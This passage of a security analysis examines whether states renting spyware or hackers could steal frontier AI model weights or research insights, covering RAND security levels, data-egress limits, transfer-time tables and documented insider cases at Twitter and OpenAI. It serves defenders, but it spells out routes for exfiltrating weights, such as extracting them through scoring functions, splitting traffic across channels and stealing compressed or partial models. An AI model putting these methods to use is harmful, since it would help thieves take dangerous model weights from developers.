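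RAND would require several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, to approve every intentional copy of the full weights, with each approval covering a fixed number of copies. This is a good rule as long as the approvers read what they approve. A company that sets up new data centres every month will produce many legitimate requests, and a busy executive may stop reading them closely.

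#### Letting people use the weights without reading them

The number of employees with access to a model matters less if they can work with it without being able to copy it. At RAND's third security level, even authorised staff may not have direct read access, and RAND suggests three ways to work without it.

One defense is to allow access to the model only through a few functions that the security team has checked. A customer sends text and gets text back. A researcher who wants to train the model further can send data through it, receive the results from its final layer, and return the signals used to adjust the model, without seeing the weights.

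Such functions are harder to design than they seem. Even if a function returns only one weight at a time, someone can call it repeatedly until they have the whole model. In a less obvious example from RAND, engineers who can choose any formula for scoring the model's output can easily use the scores to extract the weights.

The second way gives researchers more freedom by letting them run any code on the weights, but only on a server that strictly limits how much data can leave. The third lets engineers work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. That is expensive and hard to provide for hundreds of people.

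These measures fail if the attacker can bypass them. A forgotten copy on a research server is as useful to a thief as the copy that serves customers, so RAND wants companies either to prevent unauthorised copies or to search for them regularly. The software is another weak point. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" and blamed the rush to market and programs that depend on large amounts of other people's code. The problem seems to persist, judging by Google's 2026 count of flaws in software for running models.

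Confidential computing would protect the weights even on a server that an attacker has partly taken over. It keeps data encrypted in the machine's memory while the processor is using it, so an administrator can't simply read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND did not yet consider the technology ready for everyday use with models.

### Whether terabytes can leave unnoticed

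Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and an attacker has reached a machine that can read them. Copying them takes about 185 days at 1 megabit per second, but less than two days at 100 megabits per second, a speed many home internet connections can reach.

The thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a 4-bit version, a quarter of the size, still performs decently, according to RAND. Many large models also consist of partly separate components called experts, only some of which process any given piece of text, so a portion of the weights, such as a quarter, might provide dangerous capabilities. The table assumes 16-bit weights and compares two speeds with a limit modeled on RAND's, which lets out at most 1% of the file's original size per year.

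| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 20 gigabytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days | Under 2 days | 100 years |
| A 4-bit version | 500 gigabytes | 46 days | 11 hours | 25 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | Under 3 hours | About 6 years |

Compression therefore cuts a six-month transfer to weeks, but under the strictest limit the transfer still takes years. Unless the developer already keeps a compressed version to save money when serving customers, the thief also has to make one on the company's own machines, which creates another chance of detection.

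Even 185 days may not be long enough to protect the developer. The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach, which began in 2019, had about 14 months of undetected access, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris. They belonged to a Russian espionage group, and a mid-tier state that rents its tools would probably find it harder to stay hidden for that long. But a developer that lets data leave unexamined at a steady megabit per second is relying on the attacker being caught sooner.

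If the developer limits each channel separately, using several channels speeds up the theft. Ten connections at 1 megabit per second each would carry the full weights out in under 19 days. A limit on the server's total outbound rate would remove this advantage.

Limits on individual accounts can add up to more than a company intends, as RAND's sample figures show. RAND suggests that a company might allow 50 approved researchers 1 gigabyte of output each per month. One hacked account would then yield 12 gigabytes a year, a tolerable loss for a 2-terabyte model, but all 50 would yield 600 gigabytes, more than the entire 4-bit version. An attacker is unlikely to control every account, but a safe limit also has to cover the total. RAND also advises companies to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, which in this example would reduce the yearly allowance from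 20 gigabytes to 2.

#### Why the limit matters more than the first exploit

A $20 million phone exploit and a fake login page that costs almost nothing can both lead to the server that holds the model's weights. A better exploit improves the buyer's chance of getting initial access, but it doesn't let the buyer copy the weights out any faster. The developer can't know which exploits a government has bought, but it can limit how much data leaves its machines.

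The attacker could instead try to switch the limit off, which would take a different exploit, one that works on the machine enforcing it. Such an exploit would be far more useful to a thief than another way into an iPhone. At RAND's fourth level, hardware enforces the limit, so taking over the software isn't enough.

RAND reports a heated debate over these limits. Some experts called them an incredibly useful tool that need not obstruct legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to it. How well they work probably depends on the server. A server used for research experiments mostly needs to return measurements and short samples of text, so a low limit seems workable. A server that answers millions of customers sends out a great deal of data every day, and an interface that lets out only text protects it better. Limits also protect small models less than large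 ones, and RAND warns that they may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous enough to need protecting.

Limiting network traffic doesn't stop a person from copying files to a portable drive and leaving with it, as the theft from Trenchant showed. But a government that only controls an employee's phone or laptop from abroad has nobody in the building to carry a drive out.

### Insights can leave from the phone

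None of this protects an idea that two researchers discuss over lunch. Experts at the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought of insights as ideas that someone might pass on in a 30-minute call. A recording of such a call, compressed to 16 kilobits per second, is under 4 megabytes. A phone could send it in about half a minute at the speed that would take 185 days to transfer the full weights, and the recording would never pass through the server where the developer limits outgoing data.

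The experts also stressed the value of knowing what doesn't work. A company may spend months of computing time on a method before giving it up, and a single message saying so would save a competitor from repeating the work. The sender may not think of such a message as secret.

An employee's phone doesn't contain every insight in full. The thief would have to steal the code for a large training system from the company's servers. Even a technique that takes little explaining may depend on settings that nobody mentions aloud because everyone in the room knows them. A buyer with good engineers could fill in some of the gaps by experiment.

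Insights are harder to contain than weights, mainly because so many people need them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can rule out whole categories of attack on laptops and phones by keeping its weights exclusively on servers. People have to think and talk about insights, so a company can't confine them in the same way, and isolating them completely may be impossible.

The insight levels therefore add rules about phones, rooms and people to the rules that protect weights. Each level in the table includes the measures of all lower levels.

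| Level | Protecting weights | Added for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weights only on servers; hardware keys for sensitive access | Company management of phones and laptops; research shared only with teams that need it; no sensitive insights by text message or personal email |
| 3 | No direct read access; several people approve each full copy | No personal devices for AI research; work email on phones locked down or banned; formal compartments with lists of who may enter |
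| 4 | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data | Lockdown Mode or similar on phones; no outside devices in secure rooms; two people needed for access to the most sensitive insights |
| 5 | Fully isolated network, except for models in use by customers | No discussion outside approved places; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters more against commercial spyware than it appears to. At level 3, a researcher can't use her own phone for work, but the rules don't stop her from bringing it into meetings. Spyware on the phone can record the discussion even if the phone has never received a work message. Level 4 requires her to leave it outside the secure areas.

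Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also place Lockdown Mode late in this scheme, at level 4, alongside shielded rooms and travel restrictions. But a developer can adopt it without the other measures.

Compartments limit what a thief can learn from one infected phone, because only the people working on a technique know about it. The compartments depend on managers and habit at level 2, on access systems that enforce written lists at level 3, and on separate encryption keys for each compartment at level 4.

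AI tools inside the company can undo some of that work. A coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may show an employee material they aren't allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such a tool to learn things that would otherwise require more access. A junior employee's hacked laptop might then be nearly as useful as a senior employee's, so the assistant should have no wider access than the employee using it.

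Experts with a background in intelligence mostly thought that defending against states requires soundproof rooms and protection against electronic eavesdropping, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the cost. Hardly anyone denied that strong security is expensive or that leaks are a real danger. Against rented phone spyware, the cheapest physical measure, a locker for phones outside the meeting room, probably helps more than electronic shielding.

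### A senior researcher and an infrastructure engineer

Suppose a government can infect only one phone at an AI developer and has to choose between a senior researcher and an engineer who keeps the servers running.

The researcher's phone would give the state conversations about why a method works, which experiments have failed and what the next model will try. Because she advises several teams, she also knows things that the company tries to keep separate. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit people in the most sensitive compartments to one compartment or a closely related set, but they concede that this is particularly difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different fields. She may still be unable to copy the weights, since a company with well-built interfaces can let her run the model every day without giving her access to them.

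The engineer's phone contains less about how the model learns, but it would show the names of systems, the alerts sent when something breaks, and who is on duty at night. It may also show who approves changes and how carefully they check them. He may help move weights to a new data centre or maintain the settings that control what others can access. RAND puts code and settings that affect the system's security in the same sensitive category as direct access to the weights, because someone who can change the access rules may be able to give himself access.

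A state with a spyware licence but no skilled hackers would clearly do better to target the researcher. If the state has somebody who understands the subject, it can immediately use what it hears. The engineer's phone would show it how a network is laid out, but it couldn't enter that network. A state with hired operators might choose the engineer, much as GCHQ took an interest in network administrators. It would want his laptop more than his phone, though, and it would still face the approvals and the limit on outgoing data.

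The developer should give the researcher a hardened phone and a place to talk where nobody has a phone. For the engineer, it matters more that he can't change important settings alone and that he does his administrative work on a separate machine he doesn't use for email.

A few other employees are useful targets for less obvious reasons. An executive who approves copies of the weights partly controls access to them, even if she never opens the files. A member of the security team may have no access to either secret, but an intruder would learn from his messages whether the company has noticed anything. Former researchers are also attractive targets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list them as a separate risk. They remember much of what they worked on and may still chat with old colleagues, and the company no longer has any say over their phones.

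## Recorded attempts on AI developers and technology executives

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a government used commercial spyware or a hack-for-hire firm against a frontier AI developer. Four cases come closest. The evidence of phone attacks is thin and disputed, while the better-documented cases involve employees and no bought hacking tools.

| Case | Evidence that it happened | Link to a mid-tier state | Purchased hacking tool |
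|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone crashes in the US and EU, 2024–2025 | Weak: suspicious traces, which Apple attributes to an ordinary bug | None; the circumstantial evidence points to China | Unknown |
| Jeff Bezos's phone, 2018 | Weak to moderate: odd data traffic, but no spyware found | Saudi Arabia, according to his investigators; it denies this | Suspected, never identified |
| Twitter employees, 2014–2015 | Strong: a jury convicted one of them | Saudi Arabia, shown at trial | None; Saudi officials paid bribes |
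| Hidden recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Fairly strong, but no court has tried the case | Contacts with Saudi officials; no charge of acting for them | None; a hobbyist's circuit board |

### Suspicious crashes on iPhones

In June 2025 the mobile security company iVerify (2025) reported signs of zero-click attacks on iPhones in the United States and the European Union. The owners had ties to political campaigns, media organisations, governments and AI companies.

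iVerify collects crash logs from its customers' phones. In logs from nearly 50,000 devices, gathered between April 2024 and January 2025, it noticed a rare crash in the process that handles iMessage traffic. The technical report, iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name*, traces the crash to a feature that lets people send their contacts a new name or photo for themselves. If several of these updates arrive in quick succession, one part of the program can change a list while another part is still reading it, and the program ends up using memory it has already released. An attacker who could control what was in that memory might turn the crash into one step of an exploit chain. The phone processes the updates without any action by its owner.

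iVerify believed that somebody had targeted six devices. Four had the crash pattern and two showed signs that an attack had succeeded. On one phone, several folders for message attachments changed about 20 seconds after the crash and turned out to be empty, which is how spyware sometimes removes its traces. A senior EU official whose phone had crashed in this way received an Apple threat notification about a month later.

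The company announced "clear signs of successful exploitation", but conceded in its technical report that it had no conclusive proof and that the emptied folders could have an innocent explanation. It had "moderate" confidence that these were attacks. It did not demonstrate a working exploit, and it thought an attacker would probably have needed other flaws as well. Its figures for how often the crash appeared also vary, from 0.0001% to 0.0016% of the logs.

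The best reason to suspect an attack is that the crashes occurred only on the phones of people spies might want to watch. If such people made up a tenth of the sample, the probability that all four affected phones belonged to them by chance would be one in 10,000. But iVerify doesn't give their share, and it may have decided who counted as a high-value target after seeing whose phones had crashed. Journalists, campaign staff, officials and technology executives are a broad group. If they made up half the sample, the probability would be one in 16.

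Apple rejected the claim. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, said the evidence pointed to a conventional software bug that Apple had fixed in iOS 18.3, and that Apple knew of no credible sign of an attack. Apple's view deserves weight because it can see crash data from far more phones than iVerify can, but both companies have an interest in the outcome, since Apple wants to protect its reputation and iVerify wants to sell its product. The warning to the EU official doesn't settle the matter, because Apple may have detected a different attack.

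Even if iVerify is right, the attacker was probably not a mid-tier state that had bought the capability. According to iVerify, all the victims had previously been targets of the Chinese Communist Party, had business interests that mattered to it, or had campaigned against it. Some had been targets of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into telephone companies. iVerify called this evidence circumstantial and did not formally blame China. It also did not name the AI companies or say whose phones showed signs of a successful attack, so the victims may not have included anyone at a frontier developer.

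### Jeff Bezos's phone

The Bezos case has a much more plausible buyer. On 1 May 2018 Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, received a WhatsApp video from the account of the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, with whom he had recently exchanged numbers. FTI Consulting examined his iPhone for him and concluded in 2019 with "medium to high confidence" that the account had been used to hack the phone.

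FTI relied mainly on the amount of data leaving the phone. The phone had sent an average of about 430 kilobytes a day before the video arrived. That jumped to 126 megabytes within hours, and unusually large transfers continued for months. FTI also pointed to later messages from the crown prince's account that seemed to show knowledge of Bezos's private life. In January 2020 two United Nations human rights experts called for an investigation and mentioned Pegasus as a possible tool. Saudi Arabia called the accusation absurd, and NSO denied that its technology was involved.

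Security researchers found gaps in the FTI report. FTI had found no spyware on the phone, could not name the exploit, and had not yet examined the parts of the file system where an implant would be most likely to leave traces. It had also not decrypted a file that came with the video and considered doing so practically impossible, but Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab pointed out that the key should still be on the phone. The jump in data traffic is suspicious, but an online backup or a few long videos could also cause one.

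Saudi Arabia had the means to hack Bezos, since NSO's lawyers later named it as a customer. It also had a motive, because Bezos owns The Washington Post, which was publishing the Saudi critic Jamal Khashoggi. That motive has little to do with technology. Nobody has proved that an attack took place, or shown that any attackers wanted Amazon's secrets.

The alleged delivery method is the most useful detail for an AI company. Advice about links from strangers would not have helped Bezos, because the message came from a head of government's son whom he had met in person. An AI executive who raises money or negotiates for data centres in the Gulf may well have similar contacts on his phone. He could keep them on a separate phone that he never takes into research meetings.

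### The Saudi recruits at Twitter

Saudi Arabia's use of Twitter employees is much better documented, because prosecutors had to prove it to a jury. An appeals court opinion, reproduced in papers filed with the US Supreme Court (2026), describes how the contact began. In June 2014 a group of Saudi entrepreneurs visited Twitter's San Francisco offices, and an employee named Ahmad Abouammo arranged their tour. The people he met included Bader Binasaker, a close associate of Mohammed bin Salman.

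Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. That December, a Saudi official met him in London and gave him a luxury watch, which he later offered for sale, saying it was worth $42,000. After the meeting, he began repeatedly looking up private information about Twitter users, according to a Justice Department announcement reprinted by STL.News as *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as a foreign agent, among other crimes.

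The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* also names Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, and Ahmed Almutairi. Prosecutors alleged that Almutairi arranged meetings and carried messages between the employees and the Saudi government. Alzabarah looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, according to the complaint. He fled to Saudi Arabia and never stood trial. The Saudis wanted users' email addresses, IP addresses and dates of birth, including those of people who had criticised the royal family. The department noted that such details could have helped to identify and locate the users.

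In this case, a rich government without a leading hacking service got data from inside an American technology company without needing an exploit. It bribed people who already had access to the company's systems, which a spyware licence does not provide. The watch was worth less than a tenth of the price of one place in a standard European Pegasus licence a few years later, although the Saudis also paid cash. RAND's scale accounts for insiders by ranking them at OC3.

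Twitter made the spying easier by letting a partnerships manager look up dissidents' personal details, which his work does not seem to have required. An AI developer that follows RAND's advice would not give such an employee access to the weights, and even an engineer with access would need other people's approval to copy them. These rules would not stop an employee from describing what he had heard in a meeting.

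### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television's USB port. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), he is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty.

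#### What the complaint contains

The device was a small circuit board with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor, a model Amazon lists for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Leaders used the room for meetings and for briefings with government officials. Prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to be there, and that he had asked an internal tool where executives and outside partners met. Someone had also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a recorder, triggering it by speech and encrypting its memory card.

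No camera recorded who planted the device. OpenAI later put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) says footage from that day shows him planting the device. This is very unlikely, because staff had found it five days earlier. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that, also on 5 October, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet and a similar recorder.

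This is a fairly strong circumstantial case that Alfozan planted the device, but not that it recorded anything, since OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card. The complaint also does not explain why he wanted the recordings (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

#### The November filings

In a court filing of 23 November, prosecutors described hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, and many of those involved what prosecutors called possible trade secrets. Some files had AI-generated transcripts, sorted by date and named by content. He also appeared to have uploaded some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a "strategic partnership" with another company, according to The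 Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

The dates suggest that most of these recordings did not come from the device behind the television. The chatbot questions ran from 24 to 30 September, and CBS News reports that the device had been in place for only about two days when staff found it. Recordings from earlier in the month must have come from something else, perhaps another recorder or an ordinary phone.

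In the same filing, prosecutors wrote that Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was recording. He exchanged WhatsApp messages about the kingdom's AI plans with a member of the royal family and also messaged representatives of the communications ministry, according to Focal News. In May the royal family member wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", presumably meaning he agreed completely.

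In a filing on 20 November, three days before the prosecutors' filing, his lawyer had argued that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. The Los Angeles Times reports that he was a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh, and that he had talked on a podcast about returning home one day and about working with other Saudis in the Bay Area to advise Saudi companies. That work and those plans would explain some of his contacts with officials about AI, but not why he would secretly record meetings to which nobody had invited him, if that is what he did.

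#### Whether Saudi Arabia directed him

Nobody has charged Alfozan with working for Saudi Arabia. He was indicted on 27 October for intercepting conversations, not for stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). About a week before the bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign government's agent.

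At the hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. This is consistent with the earlier statement, because an employee can have his employer's secrets without having stolen them. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

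In October, however, the judge had thought there was a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). One reason was that the Saudi government had offered to help pay his bail, in an amount the judge considered "possibly limitless". Prosecutors cited his Saudi ties again on 25 November, when they asked the court to put him back in custody, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

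The bail offer shows that the Saudi government cared about Alfozan after his arrest, but governments often help citizens who are in trouble abroad, so it doesn't show that anyone there had asked him to record meetings. The Twitter case makes that suspicion reasonable. However, prosecutors in that case could show meetings, gifts and the searches that followed, and no comparable evidence about Alfozan has become public.

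#### What may have left the company

In October OpenAI said that it had "no indications" of Alfozan improperly accessing or taking model weights, source code or customer data. The filing in which prosecutors described the recordings in November didn't contradict this, since it concerned meetings and a business document. But OpenAI is the only source for the claim, and having no indications of improper access or theft is weaker than finding that neither happened.

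The recordings may still be valuable, because people can explain an important technique in a short conversation. The subjects described publicly are OpenAI's partnerships and capabilities, which could interest an investor or a competitor without helping anyone train a model. OpenAI's staff also discussed research in the conference room, so the recordings may also contain more technical material.

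If the allegations are true, someone with a $24 recorder and an employee's badge could do part of what a government would otherwise pay a spyware vendor for. But the recorder could cover only one room, and its owner had to come back to check on it. An implant on an executive's phone could have recorded her in every meeting, with no device behind the television for OpenAI's staff to find.

### How much the silence counts

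Discover-Tech reportedly targeted staff at Nvidia and Arm, though nobody has shown that it infected any of their devices. This is the closest thing to a case of a commercial seller targeting a frontier AI developer, but both companies design chips rather than frontier models. OpenAI said in 2024 that a suspected Chinese group had sent its employees malicious emails. That attempt targeted a frontier developer, but it did not come from a mid-tier state or use any tool known to have been sold commercially.

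The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that AI developers have not been targeted. Citizen Lab and Amnesty have found most of the known spyware victims because they examine the phones of journalists, activists and politicians and publish the results. An AI researcher who suspects her phone is infected is more likely to go to her employer's security team, which answers to the company's lawyers and has less reason to publish what it finds.

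The best record of hack-for-hire, the database that Reuters used, covers emails sent between 2013 and 2020, when most of today's AI companies were small or did not yet exist. It would contain few of their employees even if the Indian firms had taken every order. Phishing leaves messages in the victim's mailbox, so a large campaign against an AI developer today would be easier to notice than a zero-click attack, although the company could choose not to disclose it.

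According to The New York Times, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of employees' discussions about AI technology, but not the models themselves. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, because the hacker had taken no customer information and seemed to be a private individual. The breach became public more than a year later. A buyer of phone spyware would hope to get the same kind of discussions.

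American law seldom requires fuller disclosure. Listed companies must report cyberattacks that matter to investors, and state breach laws mostly protect personal data, so spyware that records two researchers discussing a training method may trigger neither requirement. Under California's frontier AI law, the theft of model weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury.

The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that phones haven't been attacked. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that a mid-tier state has used a purchased tool on an AI developer's employee, and thinks such an attack would have had a one-in-five chance of becoming public. Hearing of no attack should lower her estimate only to 44%. These numbers are invented, but any low chance of discovery gives a similar result.

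The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against the theft of model weights than against phone hacking. A weight thief would have to stay inside the company's systems for longer and move far more data, and the company would have stronger reasons to call in the FBI, as OpenAI did over the recorder. If such a theft had a 60% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports would lower the same starting estimate to 29%. A realistic starting estimate would be much lower, because stealing weights is much harder. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that a mid-tier state has obtained a frontier model's weights through commercial spyware or hired hackers. Developers' phones may still have been compromised, since the lack of reports is too weak a reason to assume otherwise.

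## Whether rented tools defeat security built against weaker attackers

A developer that cannot keep out the best Chinese or Russian hackers might still aim to keep out everyone else. Criminals, disgruntled employees and second-tier intelligence services far outnumber the leading cyber powers, so stopping them seems worthwhile. One objection is that a second-tier service can rent what the leading ones build, which would leave the developer protected against hardly anyone who matters. The objection has four steps:

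1. Weaker states can buy strong tools.
2. A bought tool raises the buyer's operational capacity, RAND's measure of how strong an attack is.
3. Security built for the lower category then fails against the buyer.
4. Such security therefore denies little.

Each step relies on the one before it, and they are not equally good.

### "Weaker states can buy strong tools"

There is strong evidence that rented tools defeat security built against weaker attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives the example of NSO, a private company whose iMessage exploit for years let all its clients run malware on any iPhone without the owner knowing. That access is about as good as a leading intelligence service could want.

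Some tools are also cheap. In 2024 RAND put the market price of a single zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the platform. It also mentioned a phishing service that gets past common two-step logins. The service cost $400 a month, which is within the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker.

The case against this step is that a bought tool tends to stop working sooner than a homemade one. RAND notes that attackers can generally store or use a zero-day for longer if they found it themselves, presumably because fewer people know about it. RAND research from 2017 found that outsiders took a median of five years to discover a flaw that an exploit developer already knew about. That period is probably shorter now that so many people search for flaws with AI. Customers who rent spyware can also lose access because of another customer's carelessness, and the vendor may block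 some targets.

These drawbacks limit how long a tool works and whom the buyer can attack, but they don't make it weak when it is used. Weaker states can clearly buy strong tools for attacking phones and email accounts. But an AI developer has many other weak points, and much less is on sale for attacking most of them.

### "A bought tool raises the buyer's capacity"

RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a company to steal its model weights, which it calls attack vectors. They fall into nine groups:

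- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply-chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribing employees

RAND's experts then scored how likely an operation in each category is to succeed with each attack. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, a 5 means more than 80%, and each score in between covers 20 percentage points. The last column below is this report's judgement, based on known vendors and prices.

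| Attack | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | Can a state buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Flaws that have a fix | 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Individual zero-days | 2 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Bribing employees | 1 | 4 | 4 | In part |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 2 | 4 | In part |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 2 | 4 | Hardly |
| Compromising services or equipment the company uses | 2 | 4 | 5 | Hardly |
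| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 3 | 3 | Hardly |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 3 | Hardly |

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion from 2024, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only the most widely available security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many obstacles remain. Each score is for the attacker in the category who is best at that attack. OC3 includes both criminal gangs and company insiders, so its scores for zero-days and bribery may describe different attackers.

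#### What the market sells

Six of the 38 attacks RAND lists are plainly for sale or need only cheap tools. Three exploit software flaws: those that have a patch, those the maker has only partly patched, and individual zero-days. The other three are social engineering, password cracking and the use of exposed passwords. All six belong to the first two of RAND's nine groups.

An OC3 attacker scores at least 3 on each of these six, and an OC4 attacker scores at most one point higher on any of them. So buying them can make a weak hacking service roughly as capable as a good criminal gang, at least at breaking in, but does much less to make it as capable as a leading intelligence agency.

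A state can buy only part of the work of recruiting an insider. A private investigator might research an employee and make the first approach, but someone still has to persuade her to betray her employer. Bribery scores 1 at OC2 and 4 at OC3, one of the largest jumps between neighbouring categories in RAND's scores, and stays at 4 for OC4. This supports the objection, because money can make a weak intelligence service much better at recruiting insiders. But the Saudi officials who recruited Twitter employees didn't need a spyware vendor.

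#### What the market hardly sells

RAND treats having a few zero-days and having access to them at scale as different attacks, using 2 and 50 zero-days as examples. At the market prices RAND cites, 50 would cost from $500,000 to $125 million, but probably no broker could supply 50 that fit one company's systems.

States that know of so many software flaws usually learn of them another way. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires researchers and organisations with a presence in the country to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A capable attacker can also break into the channels through which researchers report flaws to software makers. The Emirates could copy China's law, but it would collect far fewer flaws because the country has far fewer security researchers.

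Supply-chain attacks depend on people as well as code. In the SolarWinds breach, hackers hid a backdoor in an update that 18,000 organisations downloaded, then installed malware at more than 200 of them. According to Nevo, a person controlled each of those later intrusions by hand. A government that bought the malware from a vendor would still need people to run it.

Attacks that require physical access have the same problem. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the device it is plugged into, but somebody still has to leave the cable in the developer's office.

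#### The eight attacks beyond OC3

RAND counts eight attacks that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible above that. Judging by its scores, they are:

- secret backdoors in security products
- reconstructing a model by querying it
- side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical signs such as electricity use
- evading physical access controls
- breaking into secure hardware
- armed break-ins
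- getting a spy hired
- putting pressure on the organisation

A military takeover would be a ninth, but it scores above 1 only at OC5. No spyware vendor, hack-for-hire firm or exploit broker is known to sell any of the eight as a service against AI developers.

A rich government might manage one or two of them without a vendor. RAND's fourth security level includes vetting investors and others with influence over the company, presumably because they could demand access or get someone hired. A Gulf state that has invested in an AI developer may have influence that it could not get from a spyware licence. "Infeasible" is also a strong word for a score that allows up to a 20% chance of success. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

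#### Whether the scores have aged

RAND does not seem to have revised its 2024 scores for attacks on model weights. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attacks on algorithmic insights and had a different group of experts rate them. These experts considered phishing, exposed passwords and software supply-chain attacks feasible even for amateurs. Insights are easier to steal than weights, so these ratings don't revise the older scores upward. The experts also gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers converted to a five-point scale, so the new scores partly measure how much the experts agreed.

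In 2024 RAND flagged seven kinds of attack that might change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI. It didn't flag either kind of zero-day attack, but AI has since made some software flaws much cheaper to find. If that continues, access to zero-days at scale could be the first of OC4's advantages that a mid-tier state can buy.

For now, the second step is partly right. A purchase makes the buyer more capable, especially if its own intelligence service is very weak, but mostly only to a level that RAND already expects of criminals.

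### A $7 million contract beside RAND's budgets

Prices seem to point to a different conclusion, since NSO's standard European contract cost seven times the budget of an OC3 operation. The other things an operation needs look less impressive.

| | OC3 | Pegasus customer at the standard price | OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $1 million | $7 million | Up to $10 million |
| People | 10 experienced professionals | A few trained officers, helped by the vendor | 100 people experienced in various trades |
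| Time | Several months | As long as the contract lasts | A year |
| Infrastructure | Major | Servers for infecting phones and collecting data | Vast |
| State resources | None assumed | Whatever the buyer already has | Legal cover, interception of communications and more |

If "several months" means six, an OC4 operation gets 1,200 person-months of work, twenty times the 60 that an OC3 operation gets, on ten times the budget.

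If the Pegasus customer hired a hundred of the missing people at $200,000 a year each, about what some Project Raven analysts earned, they would cost $20 million and bring the total to $27 million. RAND's OC4 budget allows at most $100,000 per person, even if the operation spends nothing on tools. The budget therefore seems to describe institutions that already employ their hackers or pay them much less than the Emirates paid Americans.

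A Gulf state could afford $27 million, but it would have more trouble recruiting a hundred skilled people willing to attack an American company and getting them to work well together within a year. Some state resources, such as control of the local telephone company, would also be less useful against a target in another country.

#### Why the price understates the tool

The contract price is also a poor guide to what the customer gets. RAND warns against judging an attack by what its tools cost to develop, because a state that already has the tools pays far less for each additional attack. In RAND's example, someone estimates that a way into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that uses it in many operations spends much less than that on each.

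Vendors offer their customers a similar saving. If a vendor spends $20 million on an exploit chain and sells it to 20 governments, each government's share is $1 million, and none of them could have built the chain for that amount. Reusing the tool lowers the cost per target further. A customer that watches 15 phones at a time and replaces each target three times during the contract reaches 60 people for about $117,000 each. An operation against one AI researcher could cost little more than a tenth of the OC3 budget while using an exploit the buyer could not have built.

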